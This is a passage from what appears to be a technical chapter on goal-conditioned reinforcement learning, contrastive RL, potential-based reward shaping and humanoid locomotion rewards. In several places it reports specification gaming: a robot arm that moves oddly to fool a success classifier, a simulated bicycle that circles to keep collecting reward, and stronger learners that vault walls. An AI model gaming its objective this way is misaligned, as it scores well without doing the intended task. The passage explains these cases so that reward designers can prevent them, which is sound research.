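This is hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and co-workers introduced in 2017. The learner can also treat every state it reaches after a move as a goal for that move. The first move then becomes an example of how to set off for (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 2), the second for (1, 1) or (1, 2), and the third for (1, 2). Three moves give six examples, and the walking robot's 1,000 decisions would give 500,500.

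The 2017 method recalculates the rewards and passes them to a reinforcement learning algorithm. Goal-conditioned supervised learning uses no rewards and instead trains the policy to repeat the stored move whenever it receives the new goal. The robot's past moves thus serve as the correct answers for training, but only for goals it has already reached.

Those answers can be poor. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) point out that if a robot wanders early in training, relabelling marks the wandering as success, and the robot learns to wander. The relabelled copy also loses the information that these moves did not lead to the original goal. Their method therefore uses each episode twice. It imitates the moves for the goal reached, and it also trains a second function to estimate whether two states are a few steps apart, based on which states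 have occurred close together in the robot's experience. If this function gives 0.1 for the final state and the original goal, training shifts the estimated chance that those moves lead to the original goal towards 0.1. In their tests, the method matched or beat leading relabelling methods.

When Liu and colleagues combined relabelling with a standard algorithm and a reward for success, the arm rarely reached the goal in the robot-arm tasks. One likely reason is that, until the arm first moves the block, every relabelled goal has the block in its starting place. Relabelling also suits chess badly, because a player who has been checkmated could relabel the game as a success at reaching the final position, even though that position is not worth learning to reach.

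### Success classifiers

Relabelling needs a way to decide whether the robot has reached the goal. This is trivial on a tiled floor, but a robot with a camera will never record exactly the same image twice, so it can't rely on an exact match. A designer can instead collect images of the finished task and use them to train a classifier, a network that outputs the probability that an image shows success. The robot is then rewarded according to that probability.

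*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows how a policy can fool such a classifier. A robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without the intended behaviour. The classifier's training data included no images of that arm position labelled as failures, so it had not learned to reject the position. To prevent this in advance, the designer would need failure images from everywhere the robot might go.

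Singh and his co-workers let the policy find the failures. After each round of practice, they retrained the classifier to separate the designer's success images from the images that the policy had just produced. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(s)}{p_{\text{goal}}(s) + p_{\text{policy}}(s)},$$

where the two terms are how often state $s$ occurs among the success images and among the policy's. A trick that never occurs in the success images gets a value of zero as soon as the classifier has learned from it, so it stops paying. Real successes get the label "failure" too when the policy produces them, but because they also occur among the designer's images, their value settles around one half.

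This version needed thousands of success images. A later one started with about 80 and occasionally showed the user an image and asked whether it showed success. With 25 to 75 such questions, a real robot learned each task in one to four hours. One task was to drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. A robot rewarded according to its gripper's distance from the end point moved there in a straight line and failed. In another task, a robot had to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, and it usually chose the nearest. Unlike a single goal state, a classifier can cover several acceptable end states.

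A perfect classifier can still be of little help at the start of training. If its output is close to zero everywhere except at the goal, it is as sparse as a reward given only for success. The learner also needs a signal that shows which states lead towards the goal.

### An objective without a reward

Contrastive reinforcement learning gets this information by learning which states tend to follow which. Its objective is the discounted probability of being at the goal:

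$$\max_\pi\ (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = g).$$

Like the discounted reward for touching the far wall, this favours early arrival, but it also favours staying at the goal. (Where states vary continuously, the chance of hitting one exactly is zero, and a probability density takes its place.)

This differs from a tracking cost even when the goal is an ordinary setpoint. Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, compare a cost of $\tfrac12 x_t^2$ at each step, where $x_t$ is the distance from the goal, with a reward of $e^{-x_t^2/2}$, which is 1 at the goal and almost zero far away. In an invented example, one behaviour stays at distance 2 for 100 steps, while another moves out to distance 4 for 40 steps and then spends 60 steps at the goal.

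| Behaviour | Tracking cost (lower is better) | Goal reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at distance 2 | 100 × 2 = **200** | 100 × 0.135 = 13.5 |
| Moves away, then arrives | 40 × 8 = 320 | about **60** |

The tracking cost favours the behaviour that never reaches the goal. Lawrence and Mesbah prove that a low tracking cost guarantees a certain level of goal reward, but the reverse does not hold. They tested both objectives on a double pendulum, two linked rods that a controller must swing upright. The policy trained on the goal reward did this consistently, while the one trained on the tracking cost did it only briefly. Both results required a newer training algorithm, as neither objective was enough with the standard one.

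The goal reward is almost flat far from the goal, so maximising it directly is hard. Contrastive learning instead turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The learner picks a state and action from stored experience and looks a random number of steps ahead, on average 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The state it finds there is the correct answer, and the wrong answers are states that followed other state-action pairs. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a candidate future state into a list $\psi(s')$ of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the candidate's score. Training reduces

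$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}},$$

where $s^+$ is the state that really followed and the sum covers all $N$ candidates. With four candidates, a score of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the others gives the correct answer a probability of 71 per cent. Further training would raise it.

After enough training, the score, which plays the part of the critic, estimates

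$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted probability of being at $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the denominator is how common $g$ is among the future states in the stored experience. If $g$ makes up 1 per cent of those states overall but 4 per cent after a step to the left, that step scores $\log 4$, or 1.39. A step to the right that lowers the share to half a per cent scores −0.69. Since the denominator is the same for every action, the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to the goal. The policy learns to choose that action, and the calculation uses no reward.

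### Commanding a single goal

In earlier work on contrastive learning, people provided practice goals of varying difficulty, such as moving the hand to the block before moving the block to the bin. Liu and colleagues gave the robot only the final, hard goal in every episode. They expected this to work badly because the critic has no data about the goal until the robot reaches it, so its estimates until then should be worthless. The algorithm also does nothing explicit to encourage exploration.

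The method solved all three arm tasks and a spiral maze, in which a random policy had failed 400,000 times. The first success came after the following number of trials, averaged over runs with different random starting conditions:

| Task | Trials before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Block into a bin | 9,329 |
| Peg into a hole | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |

Success rates were considerably higher than with the human-chosen range of goals. The method also did better than a standard algorithm with hand-made dense rewards. Although nobody had broken the task into stages, the arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things of no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over.

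Runs that differed only in their random starting conditions settled on different ways of moving the block. One policy pushed it against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. Another lifted it and dropped it gently. A third used either method, depending on where the block started. All three met the goal equally well because it described only where the block should end up, but the method would matter if the bin held something fragile, such as eggs.

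Liu and colleagues ruled out the simple explanation that the policy had specialised in the hard goal. The policy was trained on many goals when it learned from stored data, and restricting that training to the hard goal made the results worse. Replacing the two lists of numbers with one large network also made the method ineffective. The researchers had no theory of why the lists mattered so much.

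### Why the method explores

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They show that, if training has aligned each state-action pair with its average future, the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward:

$$r(s) = \psi(s)^\top \psi(g).$$

This is the similarity between a state and the goal, as the network currently represents them. At the start, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all resemble the goal.

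As the robot visits states without finding the goal, the contrastive test trains the network to tell those states apart. Features the states share don't help with this, including their resemblance to the goal. In the 2025 analysis, the lists have a fixed geometric length, so training shrinks the shared part to make room for the differences. The hidden reward therefore falls in places the robot has searched, and unvisited places become relatively more attractive. Once the robot reaches the goal, the goal appears as a correct answer for the states along the successful path. Those states become more similar to the goal, and the robot repeats the path.

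To test this without a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues stored each state's list in a table and ran the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Before the first success, the states visited most often became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the table held a separate number for each pair of states instead of a list for each state, learning took about 100 times as much experience. Lists reduce the experience needed because changing one alters that state's similarity to every other state at once.

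In another experiment, the researchers changed the hidden reward directly. They gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, and the agent often detoured to the patch even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent took another route around it. A designer might use this to keep a robot out of a dangerous area, but so far the evidence comes only from a small simulated maze.

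The explanation is convincing for these simple settings, but it may not fully cover the robot arm. The proof assumes that the goal's representation stays fixed during the search, and Liu and colleagues' original lists had no fixed length. When they commanded an impossible goal in a maze, the agent headed towards it and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored. There is also no guarantee of how many trials the method needs.

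A designer can also reward exploration explicitly. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses the negative of the contrastive score as a reward, which draws the agent to states from which the future is hard to predict. This method needs no goal, so it suits a robot that should explore a building before anyone gives it a task.

### Network depth and the manner of arriving

Networks in reinforcement learning typically have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive learners with up to 1,024. They scored each by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near the goal, and 64 layers beat 4 in all ten of their main tasks. Four of them show the range:

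| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid on an open floor | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Arm pushing an object | 308 | 762 |

Deeper networks changed the behaviour as well as the score. On the open floor, a humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself at the target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In the walled maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled and collapsed. With 256 layers, one policy folded the body forward and vaulted the wall, and another sat on top of the wall and wriggled across.

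Part of the reason is that a deeper critic estimates more accurately which places are near the goal. In a maze for the four-legged robot, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route around the wall. Better estimates also led to better data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the third was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow, because the experience covered too little of the maze.

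The objective had no terms for feet, walls or falling. A more capable learner happened to move more like a person on the open floor but less like one in the maze. A designer who had watched only the 16-layer humanoid might have concluded that "be at the target" means walking, and then put a larger network into a building with partition walls. Specifying only an end state leaves open how the system reaches it. A stronger learner may reach it differently from a weaker one, so tests of the weaker one are a poor guide to what the stronger one will do. If vaulting is unacceptable, the designer has to rule it out separately.

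Deeper networks brought little or no benefit to the standard reward-based algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, and they found little evidence that depth helped contrastive learning from a fixed set of stored data. Training also took longer with more layers, rising from 1.5 hours with 4 layers to 11 hours with 64 for the humanoid on the open floor.

### Waypoints, contact and hand-made rewards

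In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), the learner works out its own intermediate goals for longer tasks. Given only the goal state, it built simulated towers of up to eight cubes, or up to five when it had to use a gripper. Two well-known methods that reward an agent for visiting surprising states failed to build the eight-cube tower within a billion steps.

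The system represents each state as a point on a sphere and places waypoints along the arc from the current state to the goal. If we ignore a learned rotation that accounts for the direction of time, two waypoints on a 90-degree arc would sit at 30 and 60 degrees. The system keeps updating the number of waypoints based on how far away the goal appears to be, then heads for the furthest one that the critic rates as reachable. With a fixed number of waypoints, it made little progress on the eight-cube tower. The waypoints form a rough target path, but the learner builds it from its own experience and replaces it every few steps.

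Tasks that depend on contact cause a different problem. An air-hockey paddle has no effect on the puck until it hits it. Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* that randomly chosen training pairs mostly show the puck gliding before or after the hit, so the critic learns little about the hit itself. They chose more of the future states from moments when the paddle was close to the puck. A real robot trained this way in simulation hit its target in 60 per cent of attempts, up from 25 per cent. The designer had to supply a rough distance at which contact happens, which is a very small hint about the path.

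*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with reward design. Its learner, given one fixed goal and no reward, did at least as well on 12 of 18 tasks as a widely used algorithm given hand-made dense rewards. This is a strong result, though the hand-made rewards did better on the other six tasks. The learner also did worse than the older contrastive method on the simulated robots that moved continuously, which are closest to the walking robot.

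### Where an end state is not enough

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where failed attempts take little time and damage nothing. If a real arm needed 30 seconds for each attempt, including putting the peg back, it would need five and a half days of continuous work to make the 15,895 attempts that led to the first success. Park and colleagues name the amount of practice required as a main limitation, and their system also received exact positions rather than camera images.

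Learning from stored data removes the need for practice, but the goal has less effect on the learned values of states further from it. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) analyses a reward of −1 for every step until the goal and 0 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, never reaching the goal is worth −100. Reaching it after 100 steps is worth about −63, which is easy to distinguish from −100, but reaching it after 1,000 steps is worth about −99.996. An error of even 0.01 in the learned values would hide that second difference.

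It can also be difficult to express the goal as a state. Many different positions are checkmate, so no single position is the goal of chess, and people usually give household robots instructions in words. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the instruction itself as the goal and trained a contrastive critic on recorded demonstrations, giving more weight to moments near the end of each one. The system outperformed earlier ones on a set of 14 real-robot tasks. But it learned from demonstrations of such tasks, so it did not have to discover success by exploring.

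Some requirements concern the whole journey rather than its end. Adding information to the state, as for the robot that had to visit the coffee machine first, can occasionally turn such a requirement into an end state. For example, "at the far wall with the battery at least 90 per cent full" limits energy use, and "at the far wall with the paint unmarked" forbids scuffing. But the end state doesn't record a near-fall on the stairs unless something counts it, and a robot that should patrol a building all night has no end state to reach.

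## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Most designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress towards a distant goal, a practice called shaping. A robot that has to cross a room might get a small reward for every step towards the far wall. But the learner maximises the total reward, and the behaviour with the highest total may have little to do with crossing the room.

### How a hint becomes a new goal

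Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The designer adds a reward of 1 for each step that brings the robot closer, but does not penalise steps back. A robot that walks straight to the goal earns 10 for its steps and 10 for arriving, or 20 in all. A robot that steps back and forth for the whole episode takes 50 forward steps and earns 50 without reaching the goal.

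Raising the value of the goal doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can still earn more by stepping to and fro before it gets there. If the goal were worth 50, going straight there would earn 60, more than the robot would earn by only stepping to and fro. But if it stepped to and fro for 90 steps and then walked to the goal, it would take 55 forward steps and earn 105. The extra 45 is the same whatever the goal is worth.

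In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and then to drive to a goal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a rider that learned to balance without intermediate rewards, receiving only a penalty for falling. It controlled the turning force on the handlebars and could lean to shift its weight. In one run, none of the first 151 rides was longer than 7 metres. On average, the rider could stay up for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls.

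For the second task, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the rider "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point. This is an example of specification gaming, since the rider earned a reward on each lap by driving towards the goal and could then drive away from it without a penalty.

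The bicycle could collect its reward again and again. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts such bonuses with a milestone bonus that the system can earn only once, for example on first reaching the middle of the room. A milestone bonus can't build up, but it can still change which behaviour is best. If the bonus is large enough, a robot will detour through the middle of the room even when the shortest route runs along the wall.

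### Rewards that cancel out

Taking away 1 for every step back would repair the example, because a forward step that the robot later undoes would then earn nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward to every step from $s$ to $s'$:

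$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential can be any function of the state, even a poorly chosen one, and the best policy stays the same. Without discounting, the potential works like height on a hill. A walker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended, and likewise a system that returns to the same state gains no net intermediate reward.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

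$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All the potentials between the first and the last cancel (a telescoping sum), as the store terms did in the stability proof for economic control. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The robot's behaviour doesn't affect where it starts, so every policy receives the same extra amount and the ranking of the policies cannot change. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, so a policy that was 3 points short of the best is still exactly 3 points short. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the result is the same because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero.

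Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward, except a rescaling of the original rewards, will change the best policy in at least one task. A designer who knows more about the particular task may still be able to use another form safely.

We can now repeat the example with $\Phi$ equal to minus the distance from the goal and no discount. Moving from 10 steps away to 9 adds $-9 - (-10) = 1$, and moving back subtracts 1.

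| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Plus 1 per step closer | Plus distance potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| To and fro for 100 steps | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| To and fro, then to the goal | 10 | 65 | 20 |

Going straight to the goal is again one of the best behaviours. It ties with dawdling because the original task had no reward for speed, and the potential doesn't add one.

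In the last column, the potential adds 10 to the two behaviours that reach the goal and nothing to the one that doesn't, compared with the original task, although the proof requires the same amount for all three. The time limit causes this difference by stopping the robot 10 steps from the goal, where the final state has a potential of −10 instead of zero.

This can change the best policy. Suppose one policy takes a risky shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the robot 20 steps away when time runs out. Another policy always stops one step short. They score 5 and 0 in the original task, but 5 and 9 with the distance potential, so the policy that never reaches the goal scores higher. Treating the potential as zero wherever an episode ends fixes this, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) traces to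 a 2017 paper by Grześ. The two policies then score 15 and 10, which restores the original gap of 5. Discounting also makes the error smaller. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), episodes can last 324 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, so the leftover term is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

With discounting, however, a robot can receive a positive shaping reward at every step without making progress. If the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that stands still 10 steps from the goal receives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step. The discounted sum of 0.1 for ever is 10, the same amount that every other policy starting there receives from the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore corrects a common description of the theorem, that a loop generates no shaping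 reward. A loop may bring a positive reward at every step, but looping cannot raise a policy's total shaping reward.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, but some help far more than others. The ideal choice is the value function of the best policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and reaching the goal is worth 10. A state one step away is then worth 10, a state two steps away 9, and a state three steps away 8.1. With these values as the potential, moving from two steps away to one adds $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, and moving from two steps away to three adds $0.9 \times 8.1 - 9 = -1.71$. In every state, the right action scores zero and a wrong one immediately scores less, so the learner no longer has a credit assignment problem.

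Nobody knows this potential before solving the task, so designers approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did so for a robot on a grid whose moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. Each attempted move towards the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares on average, so a robot 10 squares away needs about 12.5 moves. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the potential there is −12.5. When the robot had to collect numbered flags in order, they based the potential on how many it had already collected.

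A poor approximation leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much harder to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, because it can draw the learner away from the useful parts of the task. For example, straight-line distance is a bad potential if a wall separates the robot from the goal. Every step towards the door may then be penalised, and the learner may spend a long time against the wall before it learns to use the door.

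Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for Q-learning with a table, adding potential-based rewards is equivalent to raising the initial estimates for each state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The potential is thus a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks.

Even a sensible potential can mislead a learner that has not yet learned the long-term consequences of its actions. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a fatal fall 5 steps away ends the episode and raises the potential from −5 to zero. The robot therefore receives +5 for falling, as much as for five steps toward the goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* works through this problem for an agent that has to avoid lava. Halfway to the goal, the best forward step adds at most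 0.12, whereas stepping into the lava adds 0.5. Over a whole episode, the shaping total is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, and only the task's own reward differs.

Adding a constant to the potential changes these immediate rewards, but the theorem still holds. If the potential is 10 minus the distance to the goal, and is still zero at the end of an episode, a fall at 5 steps from the goal brings −5. But the final step to the goal now brings −9 from the potential, which leaves only 1 of the goal's 10 points. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how to choose the constant from the task's rewards and the learner's initial estimates, and confirms that it helps on grids and two simple control tasks.

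### Harmless hints for a running humanoid

Walking robots are a harder test because no learner is likely to find the best policy. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. The policy controlled ten leg joints, and the arms were fixed. The baseline rewards were for matching the commanded speed, acting smoothly, keeping torques modest and not falling. They then added three common hints, which were to keep the torso upright, the body 0.6 metres above the ground, and the legs symmetrical and pointing forwards.

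In one version, each hint directly rewarded the robot for being in a good posture. In another, the same function served as a potential, so the robot gained reward only when its posture improved and lost it when its posture got worse. Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times, along with a version that had no hints.

The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others, but its results were more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct hints and 2.03 for no hints. It was also much easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the direct version often became slower or less efficient as it satisfied the hint, while the potential-based version changed far less. A strong reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, since a runner's torso naturally sways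 and leans into turns.

Body height shows the same difference. The directly rewarded robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the 0.6 metres that the researchers had picked by hand. With the potential, the average was 0.639 metres, and with the baseline rewards it was slightly higher. The potential used 0.6 metres to guide learning without making it a goal.

The potential improved the gait, even though the theorem implies that it should make no difference once training is complete. Robots trained without hints ran with their legs turned inwards, which probably helped them avoid falling early in training but caused trouble in fast turns. Both kinds of hint eliminated this stance. A perfect learner would have abandoned it without hints if a better gait was available, but real training stops at a decent policy, and hints can influence which one it finds.

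Jeon and colleagues also had to depart from the formula, because using the discount factor in the potential made training unstable. They replaced it with 1 there but still discounted the rewards as usual. Their potentials were positive, so with a factor of 0.99, a robot that held a perfect posture would have lost a little reward at every step. The change removed this penalty, but the theorem then no longer strictly applied.

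### The rewards behind a 15-minute walk

Most designers of walking robots use direct rewards and rely on careful weighting. Their reward functions had often grown to 20 terms or more, with targets for posture, joint positions and foot placement. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) set out to add a term only when it was necessary for training, and ended with fewer than ten. The table sorts these terms by purpose.

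| Reward or penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds | Outcome |
| Stay up: a fixed reward for each step without a fall | Outcome, and a hint for beginners |
| Bring the swinging foot to a desired height | Hint about how to step |
| Keep the torso upright and steady | Hint about balance, partly style |
| Stay near a default pose | Style, and a guard against extreme joint angles |
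| Keep the feet parallel and uncrossed | Style, partly a hint |
| Avoid abrupt changes in the actions | Style, and smoother control on the real robot |

An episode ends if any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. Seo and colleagues also trained on mirrored versions of the robot's experience, which encourages a symmetrical gait without another reward term.

The resulting policies walked on rough ground and withstood pushes in simulation, and the researchers transferred them to two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The short list of rewards probably helped, because fewer weights mean fewer combinations to try. But the experiments varied the learning algorithm and not the list, so they don't show how much of the speed came from the simpler design. At least part of it came from training thousands of simulated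 robots in parallel with an algorithm that reuses their experience.

None of these terms has the harmless form. Each depends on the robot's present condition or its latest action, and nothing cancels it later. The reward for staying up can even conflict with walking. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at the right speed and $a$ for each step without a fall, and that early in training it falls halfway through a 1,000-step episode if it tries to walk. Walking earns $500(1+a)$ and standing still earns $1000a$, so standing earns more whenever $a$ is above 1. A robot that never fell would still earn more by walking, but one that has learned to stand still may never learn to walk that well.

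Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form where possible. This is good advice for hints, which are there to help the learner reach some other goal, but not for style terms, which are meant to change which policy is best. If the designer wants the robot to walk upright for its own sake, perhaps because people find a crouching robot alarming, a potential would cancel out over the episode and leave the best policy unchanged. Smooth actions are a requirement of the same sort, since jerky commands may be harmless in a simulator but bad for a real motor.

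One reward term often both helps the robot learn and shapes its final behaviour, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A reward for lifting the feet helps an untrained robot discover stepping, and it also gives the trained robot some clearance on uneven ground. A designer who isn't sure which effect matters can remove the term late in training and see whether the gait changes.

### A setpoint for speed

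The first term in the table contains an ordinary setpoint. During training, Seo and colleagues gave the robot a new random target speed and turning rate every 10 seconds, and in a fifth of cases told it to stand still. The error could therefore be measured at every step, as in a car's cruise control, but it was used only to calculate a score.

Jeon and colleagues' version of the reward for forward speed shows how this works:

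$$r_{\text{speed}} = 10\,e^{-(v - v_{\text{command}})^2/0.5}.$$

Ignoring sideways motion, a robot that matches the command gets a reward of 10 per step. One that is half a metre per second too slow or too fast gets about 6.1, and one that stands still when commanded to move at 1 metre per second gets about 1.4. The reward is dense, and it avoids the bicycle's problem because circling or stepping to and fro doesn't match a command to go straight ahead. Lunging forwards doesn't help either, because going too fast reduces the reward as much as going too slow by the same amount.

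Learning to follow commands for speed and direction is much easier than learning to cross a room. The robot has to learn only how to move its limbs, while something else decides where it should go, such as a person with a joystick or a planning program that turns a route into speeds. A policy that has learned only to obey commands will walk into a table if commanded in that direction.

It also helps explain why Seo and colleagues could use a discount factor as low as 0.97 for walking. At 50 steps per second, a reward one second away would then count for only about 22 per cent of an immediate one. A learner that had to find a distant door would need to give later rewards more weight, but a wrong walking speed affects the reward immediately. For following a recorded dance, they found that 0.99 worked better.

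### Phasing penalties in

Penalties that suit a trained walker can make it harder for an untrained one to learn. Suppose an untrained walker receives 0.2 per step for moving at roughly the right speed and loses 0.5 for jerky movements and odd posture. Its net reward is −0.3 per step, so its total is −6 if it falls after 20 steps and −60 if it stays up for 200. It therefore does best by falling as soon as possible. With the penalties at a tenth of their strength, each step is worth +0.15, so the total increases the longer it stays up.

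A curriculum is a planned change in the task or the reward during training. Seo and colleagues used one that raised the weights of all the penalties as the episodes grew longer. Long episodes mean that the robot has learned to stay up and can then learn to move more tidily. They report that this made exploration considerably simpler. The reward for staying up has a similar effect, because it helps keep the total for each step above zero.

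Hints should instead be phased out during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method called policy-invariant explicit shaping, which gradually shrinks the added rewards until only the original ones remain, so the final stage of training optimises the real goal, whatever form the hints took. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential can also change during training without altering the best policy.

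A curriculum can also apply to the task. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) first trained a humanoid to walk at up to 2 metres per second, then added standing and stopping, and finally running at up to 4 metres per second. They chose this order because training all the gaits together often led to conflicting rewards and unstable exploration.

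### Other ways to do without recorded motions

Designers who don't use human recordings differ in how much of the limb path they specify. A reward for speed alone specifies none of it, and Liu and Lau (2025) report in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* that policies trained this way tend to have jerky or unstable gaits. In their simulation, the robot barely lifted its feet and took uneven strides. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, without a reference, it is hard to get smooth motion that doesn't exploit flaws in the simulator.

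Peng and colleagues specified the movement in much more detail than Seo and colleagues. Their policy receives a label for the current gait, and each label switches on its own set of rewards. Walking has terms for the rhythm of foot contacts, foot clearance and a straight supporting knee. Running has terms for a strong push-off and a short time on the ground. Separating the rewards keeps the one for brief contact, which suits running, from making the robot stand badly.

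They also wanted the arms to swing as a person's do. Instead of specifying arm angles, they used the reward

$$R = -L_{\text{total}}^2 - 0.4\,(L_{\text{left}} - L_{\text{right}})^2,$$

where each $L$ is an angular momentum about the vertical axis, for the whole body, the left arm and the right arm. Striding legs twist the body, and the first term encourages the arms to cancel the twist. If one arm swings forwards while the other swings back, both turn the body in the same direction and the second term is close to zero. If both swing forwards together, their effects are opposite and the penalty grows. For example, let the legs contribute 3 units. Arms that contribute −1.5 each bring the penalty to zero, while arms at +1.5 and −1.5 leave a penalty of $9 + 0.4 \times 9 = 12.6$.

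The policy stood, walked and stopped on a real Unitree G1, but achieved running only in simulation. Peng and colleagues show that the arms and legs largely cancel each other, but they don't compare the robot with one trained on fewer reward terms, so the value of each extra term remains unclear. Some natural features need no term. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid landed on its heels and pushed off from its toes although no term rewarded either, possibly because its joints were fairly soft.

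Liu and Lau used a simpler model to provide the intermediate reward. They first trained a two-dimensional model with one central mass, two springy legs and point feet, and rewarded it only for its speed. It learned a stable walk in about half a million training steps. They recorded its body height and foot positions, then trained a full simulated humanoid with 21 joints. Half of the humanoid's reward came from matching the target speed, and half came from a classifier that compared its body height and foot positions with the simple model's, so the reward set no targets for individual joints.

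At 4 metres per second, the humanoid's movements were on average 44 per cent closer to the simple model's with this method than with training on speed alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the humanoid had learned to resemble that model. It did step higher and move more symmetrically. However, it could not drift sideways or turn in the simulation, and Liu and Lau have not tried the method on a real robot.

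*FORGE* (2026) also starts with a simplified model, but trains it with a fuller set of rewards, covering commanded speed, step timing, gait shape and smoothness. The model then generates whole-body reference motions that a second policy learns to track, so the method needs no human recordings. *FORGE* includes arm movements in the simplified model, although they hardly affect its balance, because they give the second policy a more natural motion to follow.

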